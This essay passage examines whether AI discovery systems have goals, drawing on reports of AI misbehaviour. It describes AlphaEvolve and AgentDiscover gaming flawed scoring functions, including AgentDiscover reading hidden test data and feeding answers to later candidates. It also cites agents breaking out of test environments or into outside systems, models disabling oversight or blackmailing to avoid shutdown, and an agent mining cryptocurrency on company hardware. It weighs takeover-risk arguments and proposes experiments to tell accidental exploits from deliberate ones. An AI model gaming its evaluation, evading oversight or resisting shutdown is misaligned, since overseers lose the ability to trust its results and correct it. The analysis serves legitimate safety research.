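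### A team or a division of labour?

A sceptic could say that none of this requires a group agent. People wrote the role prompts, the review rules and the task queue, so what looks like a shared purpose is a designed division of labour. Aletheia fits this view especially well, because its three roles are the same model with different instructions, and a short flowchart explains how they interact.

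Human design doesn't settle whether the team itself has a goal, because people also design companies and write their job descriptions, and List and Pettit still count many companies as agents. A better test, based on Dennett's principle, is whether attributing an aim to the whole team helps us predict anything that the roles alone do not. For Aletheia, it helps us predict very little that the flowchart doesn't already show. For the co-mathematician, it may help more. The rules require a reviewer to approve or reject a report, but they don't specify that the team will return to a question after a workstream has set it aside. Someone who assumed that the team was trying to answer Lackenby's question would have been less surprised when it did.

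An experimenter could test this by secretly giving one workstream an easier question while leaving the approved goals unchanged. If the reviewers noticed and restored the original question, the team would have corrected the drift. The experimenter could then repeat the test with reviewers who had never seen the approved goals. If these reviewers did not restore the question, the earlier correction would have depended on the text that the user approved at the start. Zheng and colleagues report no such experiment.

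## Does exploiting a flawed scoring function show that the system wants a high score?

An experimenter can find out what a system aims at by giving it two conflicting targets. A flawed scoring function creates such a conflict by accident when it gives high scores to something its designer never wanted, because the system then cannot both maximise the score and do the intended task. Specification gaming means scoring well in a way that the scoring function allows but its designer did not intend. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call it "reward hacking".

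When a system games its scoring function, it is fair to say that the loop as a whole pursues only a high score, because its selection depends on nothing else. But the exploit alone provides very little evidence about the model inside the loop.

### An impossible score

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve was the one where it kept finding irregular functions that exploited errors in the scoring. Pick two numbers independently from the same distribution, with density f, and subtract one from the other. The density of the difference at a point t is

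g(t) = ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx,

and the problem is to keep g as high as possible over the whole range from 0 to 1. The score is the lowest value of g in that range. Mathematicians had already proved that no f can score more than 0.411, so a higher score has to be an error. AlphaEvolve always ended up with what Georgiev and colleagues call "impossibly high scores".

The scoring function used numerical integration, which estimates an integral from a limited number of points. Suppose a checker estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 points between 0 and 1, and the curve is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width one-millionth at each of these points. The true area is 0.001, but the checker would report 1. AlphaEvolve's functions may have looked quite different, but their scores also benefited from the difference between an integral and its estimate.

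Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would use search mode and allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. For such a function, g consists of straight segments, so its lowest point is at a corner or at an end of the range. A finite sum gives the exact value of g at each of these points. They have not tested this on the original problem, but the same set-up improved the known bounds on several related problems.

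They saw this "cheating phenomenon" on other problems too. Some scoring functions checked a condition, such as whether a function is positive, only at selected points, and others relied on answers from a cheap language model. Stricter checks take more computing time. On one problem they compared a fast verifier that rounds its numbers with a slower one that uses exact fractions, and on another they rechecked the results on a finer grid after the run.

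### When the right answer scores too low

AgentDiscover had a similar problem on a signal-processing task, where a program has to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The original scoring function never checked the length of the output. One candidate returned a signal with only two values, which cannot change direction and so counts as perfectly smooth. It scored 0.9259. Farahbakhsh and colleagues added the missing check and ran the systems again:

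| System | Original scoring function | Corrected scoring function |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |

The systems' ranking stayed the same, but AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the original scores for the other four systems came from earlier runs.

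With the length check in place, the exact clean signal scores 0.727, which is lower than the scores of all five systems. The scoring function penalises the signal for its own oscillations, so an answer that is too smooth can score higher than the correct one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept this penalty so that their scores would be comparable with earlier work.

A program that smooths a signal slightly too much scores well in a way the designer did not intend, just as the two-value signal does. Few people would accuse the program of cheating, but the two cases differ mostly in how easily a person can spot the problem.

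A missing check also distorted the scores on a task about rearranging a table. A candidate that discarded the table and returned copies of a single row scored 0.994, while the best valid rearrangement scored 0.737.

Sometimes the formula is fine but the tests cover too few cases, as in the nine programming-contest runs that did better on public tests but worse on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfitted in this way on at least 30% of the problems scored, but their table shows three: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). GEPA overfitted on 1 of 7.

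The losses varied widely. EvoX never lost more than 45 rating points, while OpenEvolve lost 1,995 on one problem. On another problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did, which suggests that overfitting is better evidence about the tests than about the system.

Overfitting can happen even if nothing in the system aims at the public tests. Suppose 100 programs are equally good but their public scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring program is keeping the luckiest one, and that program's advantage will disappear on new tests.

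### Exploits without intention

Evolutionary search exploits flawed scoring functions even without a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects examples from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures through random changes and selection. In one experiment, the scoring function rewarded creatures for moving fast, and selection produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. The random changes were made without predicting their effects, so the exploit shows only what the scoring function rewarded.

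A language model could supply exploits just as innocently. Suppose that one proposal in 200 contains a mistake that the scoring function happens to reward with an unbeatable score. The chance that at least one of 500 independent proposals contains it is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A loop that keeps the best program would therefore end with an exploit in about 92% of its runs, although only 0.5% of the model's proposals were exploits. So the model may hardly ever propose an exploit even if nearly every finished result is one.

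Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "figured out a way to cheat", but selection could explain the irregular functions equally well. They say this happened "eventually", which fits either selection of a candidate that exploited the flaw by chance or a model that gradually learned from the scores in its prompts.

### Signs that a model can recognise a flaw

A language model can fit its proposals to the scoring function rather than making random changes. On several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve guessed the form of the best possible function immediately or after one or two rounds, apparently because the model recognised the formula behind the score. On the block-stacking puzzle, where the model could read the scoring code, it built the code's tolerance for rounding errors into its answer to make sure that the stack would pass. This was legitimate, but a model that can use such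 a detail to satisfy a check could also use a flaw to get around one.

AgentDiscover provides more direct evidence. In one task, a program has to distribute computing work without seeing the next workload, and the score depends on how well its plan suits that workload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had hidden the workload data from the agent, but it found two ways to obtain them. First, it submitted candidate programs that could read the data during scoring, which raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. Second, some candidates passed information about the workloads back to the agent, and later candidates contained the answers. This raised the best score to 0.201, compared with 0.153 without cheating.

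Selection by score does not explain the second case well. Passing information back doesn't improve a candidate's own score, so a fixed search rule would not favour it. The benefit comes only when the agent uses the information in a later candidate. The agent read what came back and wrote the next program, so it must have used information that was supposed to be hidden.

The agent may not have planned this from the start. Programmers often make a program display its inputs to find mistakes, and the agent could have done the same and noticed the opportunity afterwards. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report what the agent did but not what it wrote while doing it. The agent could also have exploited the flaw out of obedience, by taking literally the task file's instruction to beat the target, without wanting a high score.

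METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that acted outside their bounds in July's Hugging Face incident did so mainly to understand how they were scored. An agent that investigates its scoring is acting more deliberately than one that finds a flaw by chance, but it could have several reasons to investigate.

### Testing proposals before selection

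To distinguish an accident from a choice, an experimenter has to look at proposals before any selection. They could take a task whose scoring function has a known flaw, send the same starting program to a model 200 times, each time in a new conversation, and count the exploits among the replies.

In the first version of the experiment, the model sees only the task and the starting program, without the scoring code, any scores or earlier candidates. Any exploits are accidents or habits from training, because the model has no information about this flaw. Suppose one in 200 replies contains an exploit.

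In the second version, the model also sees the flawed scoring code. If 40 of the 200 replies now contain the exploit, the model is responding to the flaw. Selection cannot explain this, because no replies have been selected yet.

The experimenter could also show the model a corrected version of the scoring code while the scaffold continued to use the flawed one. The model could not then find the flaw by reading the code. If the first proposals did not exploit the flaw but most did after many rounds, either selection spread an accidental exploit or the model worked out from the results what the scaffold was rewarding. The experimenter could largely rule out the second explanation by having the scaffold use the scores to choose parents but leave them out of the prompt.

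Even then, the chosen parents would carry some information about the score. In an experiment on the distribution of prime numbers, Georgiev and colleagues told the model only that a hidden evaluation function had something to do with number theory. They showed it the best function so far and asked it to guess the general form of the solution. The model recognised the importance of the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers with a repeated prime factor and otherwise 1 or −1, depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. This function is the key to good solutions, although the final score of 0.938 fell short of the 0.993 that mathematicians had reached with the same method. A model can evidently learn something about a hidden scoring function from the candidates that do well on it, so the first proposals, made before any parents are chosen by score, are the cleanest evidence.

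Even if the second version of the experiment shows the model choosing to exploit the flaw, the model may have taken the scoring code as the real definition of the task. To test this, the experimenter could repeat that version with one extra sentence saying that people want only solutions to the task as described. The scoring function would stay the same, so an exploit would still get a high score.

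If the number of exploits fell from 40 to about one, the model was probably doing what it thought people wanted. If it stayed near 40, the model would be putting the score ahead of a clearly stated wish, which would be much better evidence that it wants a high score, at least in this setting. A count near 40 could also mean that the model is bad at following instructions, so the experimenter would need to check whether it follows similar instructions when no score is at stake.

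Pelleriti and colleagues could adapt their replay experiment for this purpose by starting from the prompt that came just before an exploit first appeared. They would need many more than ten replies per prompt, because an accident that happens once in 200 replies would show up in only about 5% of sets of ten.

AgentDiscover's records allow an easier check, because they include the agent's own score predictions. If the agent predicted about 0.93 for the two-value signal, it expected the scoring function to reward an answer no engineer could use. If it predicted a low score, the high score was unexpected, and the agent's next step would be more informative. An agent trying to recover the signal would have gone back to full-length outputs or recorded the flaw as a lesson, while one trying only to raise its score would have kept the two values.

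## What follows for arguments about catastrophic risk?

The argument for catastrophic risk rests on three claims: very capable research requires planning for effects on the world, systems that plan this way acquire goals beyond their tasks, and such goals lead them to seek power and resist correction. AlphaEvolve seems to be a problem for the first claim, because it improves on published mathematics with a search rule that mostly doesn't look ahead. How serious the problem is depends on the supposed source of the danger, and some of the people most worried about AI don't think the source is a system that wants things.

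### Capability as a service

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become extremely capable as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, without any system that has goals of its own. His essay *The Resource Frame* (2026) explains why most people expect otherwise. Every intelligence we know came from evolution, which selects whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so we expect an intelligent machine to protect itself and resist limits. AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors on training tasks, an objective that doesn't include the model's own survival, and they keep the architectures and training methods that produce useful systems.

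Drexler concludes that AI systems, by default, apply their intelligence only when someone gives them a task or a role. He would organise large projects the way companies and governments already do. Some AI systems would draft alternative plans and others would analyse them. People would choose a plan or ask for changes. Other systems would then carry out the plan with limited authority and resources, while others monitored the results. Each system's role would limit it, so its builders could make it as intelligent as possible.

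AlphaEvolve is a small working example of this arrangement. The model drafts programs, the scoring function assesses them, and people choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer. Drexler thinks that people who expect disaster must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only examples of designs that remain steerable.

That would be a good reply to someone who made the universal claim, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, does not make it. In a September 2021 conversation with Ngo about how hard it will be to make AI safe, Yudkowsky said that his view of intelligence rules out very little in principle, and that much of his concern is about what people will build first. In his analogy, someone could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars and can't drive blue ones, but the first AI that training makes good at driving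 red cars will probably drive blue cars too. Examples of safe designs therefore don't refute his prediction about which designs will come first.

### The danger in the search

Yudkowsky also locates the danger in the search itself, which Drexler's division into roles does not remove. He described the dangerous kind of problem as a search for "states that get fed into a result function and then a result-scoring function". This is close to a specification of AlphaEvolve, in which the state is a program, running it gives a result, and the scoring function rates that result. He told Ngo that a search like this becomes dangerous when it is strong enough, regardless of what carries it out.

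To show that no mind is necessary, he imagined a faulty time machine whose outputs always lead to more paperclips. If killing the people who built it would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will get them killed. The danger depends on which actions produce paperclips, not on how the machine finds them. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a similar conversation, in which one speaker says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search and that people wrongly look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

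On this view, a system that only writes plans is not much safer than one that carries them out. Ngo suggested a planner that solves hypothetical problems and never acts. Yudkowsky granted it might be somewhat safer, but said anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical problem without changing anything inside the planner. Nate Soares, the moderator, who also works at MIRI, pointed out that describing a plan still differs from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought a single extra command could turn the planner into the more dangerous system.

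Suppose that AlphaEvolve's fixed loop evolves schedules for a power grid, and a simulator scores each schedule by its fuel cost. One candidate in 1,000 runs an old coal plant beside a town on still nights, when the smoke cannot disperse. Running the plant makes these schedules cheaper than all the others, and the score does not measure smoke. If the candidates are independent, a loop that tries ten schedules will return a polluting schedule about 1% of the time, and a loop that tries 5,000 will do so more than 99% of the time. Neither the model nor the search rule aims to pollute the town, but a longer search makes this rare outcome the usual one, as it does with exploits of a flawed score.

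Yudkowsky is therefore right that harm does not require a part with harmful goals. But if every search for effective plans counts as consequentialist, then research on the real world requires consequentialism almost by definition, and it no longer follows that the system doing the research has goals beyond its task. The grid loop stops when its budget ends, and it does nothing to prevent people from adding smoke to the score. Its danger is that people will use a bad schedule, though they can inspect the schedule before using it.

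Much of the disagreement is about how far people can rely on inspection. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system is lethal if it designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He also said that the danger depends on how hard a system has to work to find a plan. If the plan were easy to find, people would not need the system.

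Drexler proposes that other AI systems evaluate the plans alongside people. That should work for the coal plant, which any engineer would notice in the schedule. It would be less reliable for a plan whose workings nobody understands. Even in mathematics, the AI co-mathematician's reviewer agents sometimes approved arguments that were wrong.

### What Yudkowsky granted about mathematics

Yudkowsky's view does not rule out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, a possibility Ngo asked him about. Yudkowsky thought people might be able to build a shallow system that proved a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge number of memorised patterns with a very deep search. Human mathematicians pursue goals all the time, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But in a machine, he said, an outer framework like that of AlphaZero,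 a program that taught itself board games, could supply the direction. The result might be superhuman at formal proofs "but not agentic".

AlphaEvolve resembles this description, although it mostly produces constructions instead of proofs. Its success is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky's position, since he had allowed for something similar almost four years earlier. It is better evidence against the stronger claim that all capable research needs a persistent planner.

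Yudkowsky accepted or gave three reasons why science is harder than proving theorems that a computer can check:

- People have to understand and judge the answers.
- A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world.
- Someone has to design experiments, which means choosing a set-up because its possible results would distinguish between hypotheses.

AlphaEvolve avoids nearly all of this in its mathematical work. A fixed program judges the candidates, the circles are not physical objects, and the only experiment is running the code. Yudkowsky also described an intermediate case, an AI that analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. He considered this more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less so than active science.

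He had another reason to take little comfort from mathematics. He thinks someone will have to use AI to stop others from building one that destroys the world, and he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that. Readers who reject this picture can still accept the narrower point that a safe use of AI may not replace the dangerous ones.

### When attempts are expensive

AlphaEvolve shows that a system can make discoveries without a persistent planner if it works on abstract objects that can be scored quickly and reliably. Its method relies on testing thousands of candidates, so it is much less practical when each test is slow. If each candidate were a new alloy that took a month to test, one laboratory testing one at a time would need about 167 years for 2,000 tests. A hundred such laboratories could finish in 20 months, but they would have to choose many alloys before seeing most of the results.

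The researchers could replace the laboratory with a simulator. The loop would then find errors in the simulator, as AlphaEvolve found errors in numerical integration. Or they could test fewer alloys and plan each test by predicting what the alloy would do and what they would learn from it. An expensive score therefore slows selection and makes planning more valuable.

The results in Lean also weaken the case for research without planning. Lean checks proofs reliably and with little compute, but it gives an unfinished proof no score that a search could improve. Models have nonetheless solved open problems in Lean using simple agent loops, where they choose their own lemmas and approaches. So even within mathematics, some of the best results now come from systems in which a model does at least some of the planning.

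That planning was about how to prove a theorem, and success at it does not show that the models had any other goal. But the models are general-purpose, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a narrow system directed by an outer framework. Their generality fits his warning that skill at proving theorems has a lot in common with other skills. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so general-purpose agents already have some abilities that proving theorems does not require.

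He also expected that people could make a dangerous AI more capable by running it with more computing power. AI that plays games by searching ahead works this way, since more computing power lets it search more deeply. GPT-3 had no similar way to use extra computing power, and he thought this made it a poor guide to the future. A scaffold provides one, since scaffolded systems solve more problems when they have more computing power. Judging a model by what it can do in one call would miss this improvement.

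### Do long tasks create wants?

Even if capable research needs planning, the argument for catastrophic risk still needs a reason why planners would acquire goals beyond their tasks. Soares (2023) tries to give one in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. In his behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

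Soares argues, as MIRI does, that a system that finishes long tasks must keep returning to its target after setbacks. He regards this as nearly a tautology. He adds, with what he calls even less argument, that the target need not be the one developers trained for, so the system may treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

AgentDiscover does return to the same target after failures and resets, but the scaffold gives it that target in a text file. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has similarly replied to Soares that if an AI wants things only in the sense that it finds good strategies for whatever its prompt asks, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt, but the arguments about risk depend on people being unable to do this.

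Such an AI still wants things, as one could reply to Christiano, and that is all Soares claims in the title of his essay. But the argument for catastrophe needs more, because persistence is dangerous in the way Soares describes only if the AI's target stays the same when people try to change it. That depends on his less supported claim about training.

A critical review beneath Soares's essay lists three ways such a system might still be safe. It could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh its other aims. Its wants could take a form that does not make betrayal attractive in unfamiliar situations. Or people could decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer finds all three difficult but thinks the essay should have discussed them. The reviewer also notes, in Soares's favour, that people who worry about AI are relieved when models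 don't pursue long-term goals, while companies treat this as a defect to fix.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much the choice of training tasks would help. Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass humans without acquiring goals about the real world. He argued that humans seek power partly because their ancestors benefited from it, whereas an AI training on mathematics would not. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected for chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities were general enough for nuclear physics, even though evolution never selected for building nuclear power plants.

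Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what proving theorems requires will underestimate how much it shares with other skills. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make us overestimate the overlap, because we lump abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything able to see could also hear. We can't tell from these general considerations whether the models in discovery systems have goals of their own, so experiments that give a model conflicting targets would be more informative.

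### An optimiser around the model

Another argument does not require the model to have lasting goals. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac describes a hypothetical language model that is very capable but has no wants, no memory and no ability to plan for longer than about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

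In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed, or placed a large number of orders. In the worst case, the attempts are badly coordinated, and one of the calls to the model writes a better program to control them. Later calls spread copies across other computers and add a shared database, and the best-organised group of programs shuts down the rest. The model's weights never change, because the improvement happens in the programs around it.

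The script in the story is an outer loop, and people already write those. AlphaEvolve's loop differs from the script in that its scoring function is separate from the model and the loop cannot rewrite itself. Some newer systems are closer to the story. In AgentDiscover, the model leaves tools for later sessions, and in Meta-Harness it designs scaffolds for other models, although people still control the program that runs the whole process.

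The long series of successful repairs is the least convincing part of the story. Veedrac admits that code is fragile and that errors accumulate, yet in the worst case the system overcomes these problems without outside help. One commenter on the essay objects that it presents an intuition as an argument, and rejects the idea that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power". The loops with random proposers give this objection some support. When they drew more candidates, they optimised better and scored higher on MEG, the measure of goal-directedness. But this does not refute Veedrac's more modest point that a model can produce a goal-directed system without being one.

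### Power as a by-product

Drexler accepts that self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal. But he argues that their usefulness gives a system a reason to seek them only if it acts on final goals, and that many people forget this condition. In *The Resource Frame*, he notes that training a program to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. Yudkowsky's time machine has no wants either, yet its outputs would include any acquisition of power that led to more paperclips.

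A fixed loop shows that both are partly right. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, an evolved program that found a way to use extra processors or exceed its time limit could test more arrangements and get a higher score. Unless the scaffold prevented this, the search rule would favour that program, so selection can produce programs that acquire resources without a goal or a plan.

A program gains nothing by preventing people from shutting down the whole run, because the scaffold gives each program its score when its own test ends. It might gain by deleting its rivals from the archive, if it had access. A programmer can work out such incentives by asking which actions would raise a program's score or its chance of becoming a parent, and then block those actions.

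This analysis is harder for a model that directs its own search, because the model can consider effects beyond a single test. It could predict that a longer session or a larger budget would improve the final result. That is a possible reason to resist limits, but the model would do so only if it prioritised the result over the limits. AgentDiscover's agents often end their own sessions when they judge that they have stalled, which would not be expected of a system trying to preserve itself.

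### Will builders keep the fixed loop?

Even if fixed loops are safer, people may stop using them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who distinguished tool AIs from agent AIs. A tool calculates which action would best achieve something and displays the answer, as a map application does with a route, while an agent calculates the best action and takes it. Karnofsky thought developers could keep calculation separate from action and build very powerful tools.

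Gwern argues that competition will favour agents because people are slow. If people account for a share h of the time that a process takes, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a mathematician's work takes up a fraction h of a project's time, speeding up the AI system can make the project at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose that the mathematician spends four hours preparing a problem and interpreting the results, and AlphaEvolve runs for twelve. An infinitely fast AlphaEvolve would make the project only four times as fast. Any further gain would require giving the model some of the mathematician's work.

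Gwern's example of how this ends is chess in which people play with computer help. At first the people chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked from the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern argues that agents will also be better at thinking, because a system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which tools to use. He gives a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool AI, because it can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when action helps, which may take a lot of data.

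Discovery systems give his argument mixed support. AgentDiscover and CORAL both put the model in charge, but AgentDiscover beat the conventional scaffolds on the processor task, while CORAL lost to EvoX. Builders who have a reliable score that is easy to compute may lose little by keeping a fixed loop.

The pressure to make AI systems more agentic is greater in other kinds of work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that AI companies are doing this because users want it and it makes business sense. It adds that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wishing for them, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agentic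 systems, but he expects the pressure to remain.

### Can people read the goal?

Developers can give the model more control without hiding its goals. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. These agents are scaffolds that store goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. People can read an agent's plans, edit its goals, and tell it what they want in words instead of designing a reward that approximates it. Christiano has similarly favoured systems that work through steps people can understand over single models trained to get results by any route.

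AgentDiscover shows why this view is attractive. Its target, ideas and lessons are all written down, so if the model had an unusual plan that took several sessions, the plan would probably leave some trace in these records. A single model that did all this work in its activations would be far harder to supervise.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, thinks that the written goal is only one source of a system's goal-directedness. Its *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which comes from a visible loop that keeps a model running until it finishes, from implicit agency, which nobody designed. It traces implicit agency to the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate human writing, much of which expresses goals, including the wish to stay alive. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for acting as a coherent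 agent that gets results.

Drexler partly agrees. He calls the influence of human writing "the mimicry channel" in *The Resource Frame* and expects it to cause trouble. But he thinks habits a model has picked up from text depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drive to survive. LawZero doubts that developers can reliably suppress a drive that training has put deep inside a model.

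The evidence that LawZero cites is uneven. When researchers told several models to pursue a goal "at all costs" and then put obstacles in the way, some of the models disabled their oversight, but the prompt had supplied both the goal and the urgency. In a test set at a fictional company, models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown, but Claude stopped when the researchers told it to put ethical principles first. This is some evidence that models can have goals nobody wrote for them, and that people can change those goals with written instructions.

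An incident at Alibaba is more troubling because nobody staged it. In a December 2025 preprint, the company's researchers reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside computer and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero does not say what the agent's task was, so we cannot judge whether mining served that task, imitated something in the training data or reflected a more lasting aim. But the company's security department noticed the activity before the researchers did, so a readable task description was evidently not enough to reveal what the agent was doing.

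LawZero proposes an alternative that Bengio calls Scientist AI. Its core would be a model that estimates whether statements about the world are true. LawZero argues that there would be no reason for such a model to become goal-seeking, because its objective is never merely to reproduce human writing. LawZero left the details of the design, and whether it works, for a later essay.

If the design worked, it would remove the danger from the model's own aims but not the danger from the search around it. Suppose that people asked the model whether each of a million grid schedules would reduce fuel costs, and kept the best. The model would answer honestly, but the loop around it would still find the coal plant. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the search would be as dangerous as before. If people also thought to ask whether each schedule would harm anyone, an honest model would help them reject the bad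 ones.

### Three cases

These arguments concern three different failures. First, a score can rise without the improvement it is supposed to measure. Second, a score can measure a real improvement while something it doesn't measure gets worse, such as the air in a town beside a coal plant. Third, a proposer could have aims of its own that conflict with what people asked for.

Drexler worries most about cases like the coal plant. *The Resource Frame* gives the example of social media, where algorithms that successfully increased engagement also produced addiction and polarisation. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will want things, but both think a system can cause serious harm by doing what people selected it to do.

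The likelihood of each failure depends on the kind of score and on who directs the search:

| | Fixed loop with a mathematical score | Fixed loop scored on real-world outcomes | Model that directs its own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AlphaEvolve packing circles | The same loop writing grid schedules | AgentDiscover |
| Who can read the goal? | Anyone who can read the scoring code | Anyone can read the code, but it takes knowledge of the grid to foresee what a high score will involve | Anyone can read the task file, but nobody can fully read what training has put into the model |
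| Who can change it? | The user, before a run | The operator, though the townspeople may have no say | The user can rewrite the task file, but changing the model itself would take further training |
| Who can end it? | The user | The operator can stop the loop, but a schedule already in use has effects until someone replaces it | The user, as long as the agent cannot act outside its sandbox |
| Likeliest failure | A bad score | Harmful effects of a score faithfully pursued | A bad score that the model exploits knowingly, although aims of its own would do most damage here |

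In the mathematical loop, a proposer with its own aims would have little opportunity to pursue them, because it has no memory between calls and the final output is an arrangement of circles.

The same proposer could do more harm in the grid loop. The search rule removes programs that score badly, but it does not remove a harmful instruction that leaves the simulated cost unchanged. Such an instruction could remain in the winning program and take effect when the operator used that program. This is less likely than the coal plant case, because it requires a model that intends harm or makes a very unlikely mistake. But a better cost estimate would not prevent it, so someone would have to read the program as well as its score.

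Even when a model directs its own search, most of the known failures in mathematical discovery are cases where it exploited the way its results were scored. These cases do not show that the model had aims of its own. But if a model did have such aims, it could pursue them for longest when directing its own search, and a user who read only the task file would not find out.
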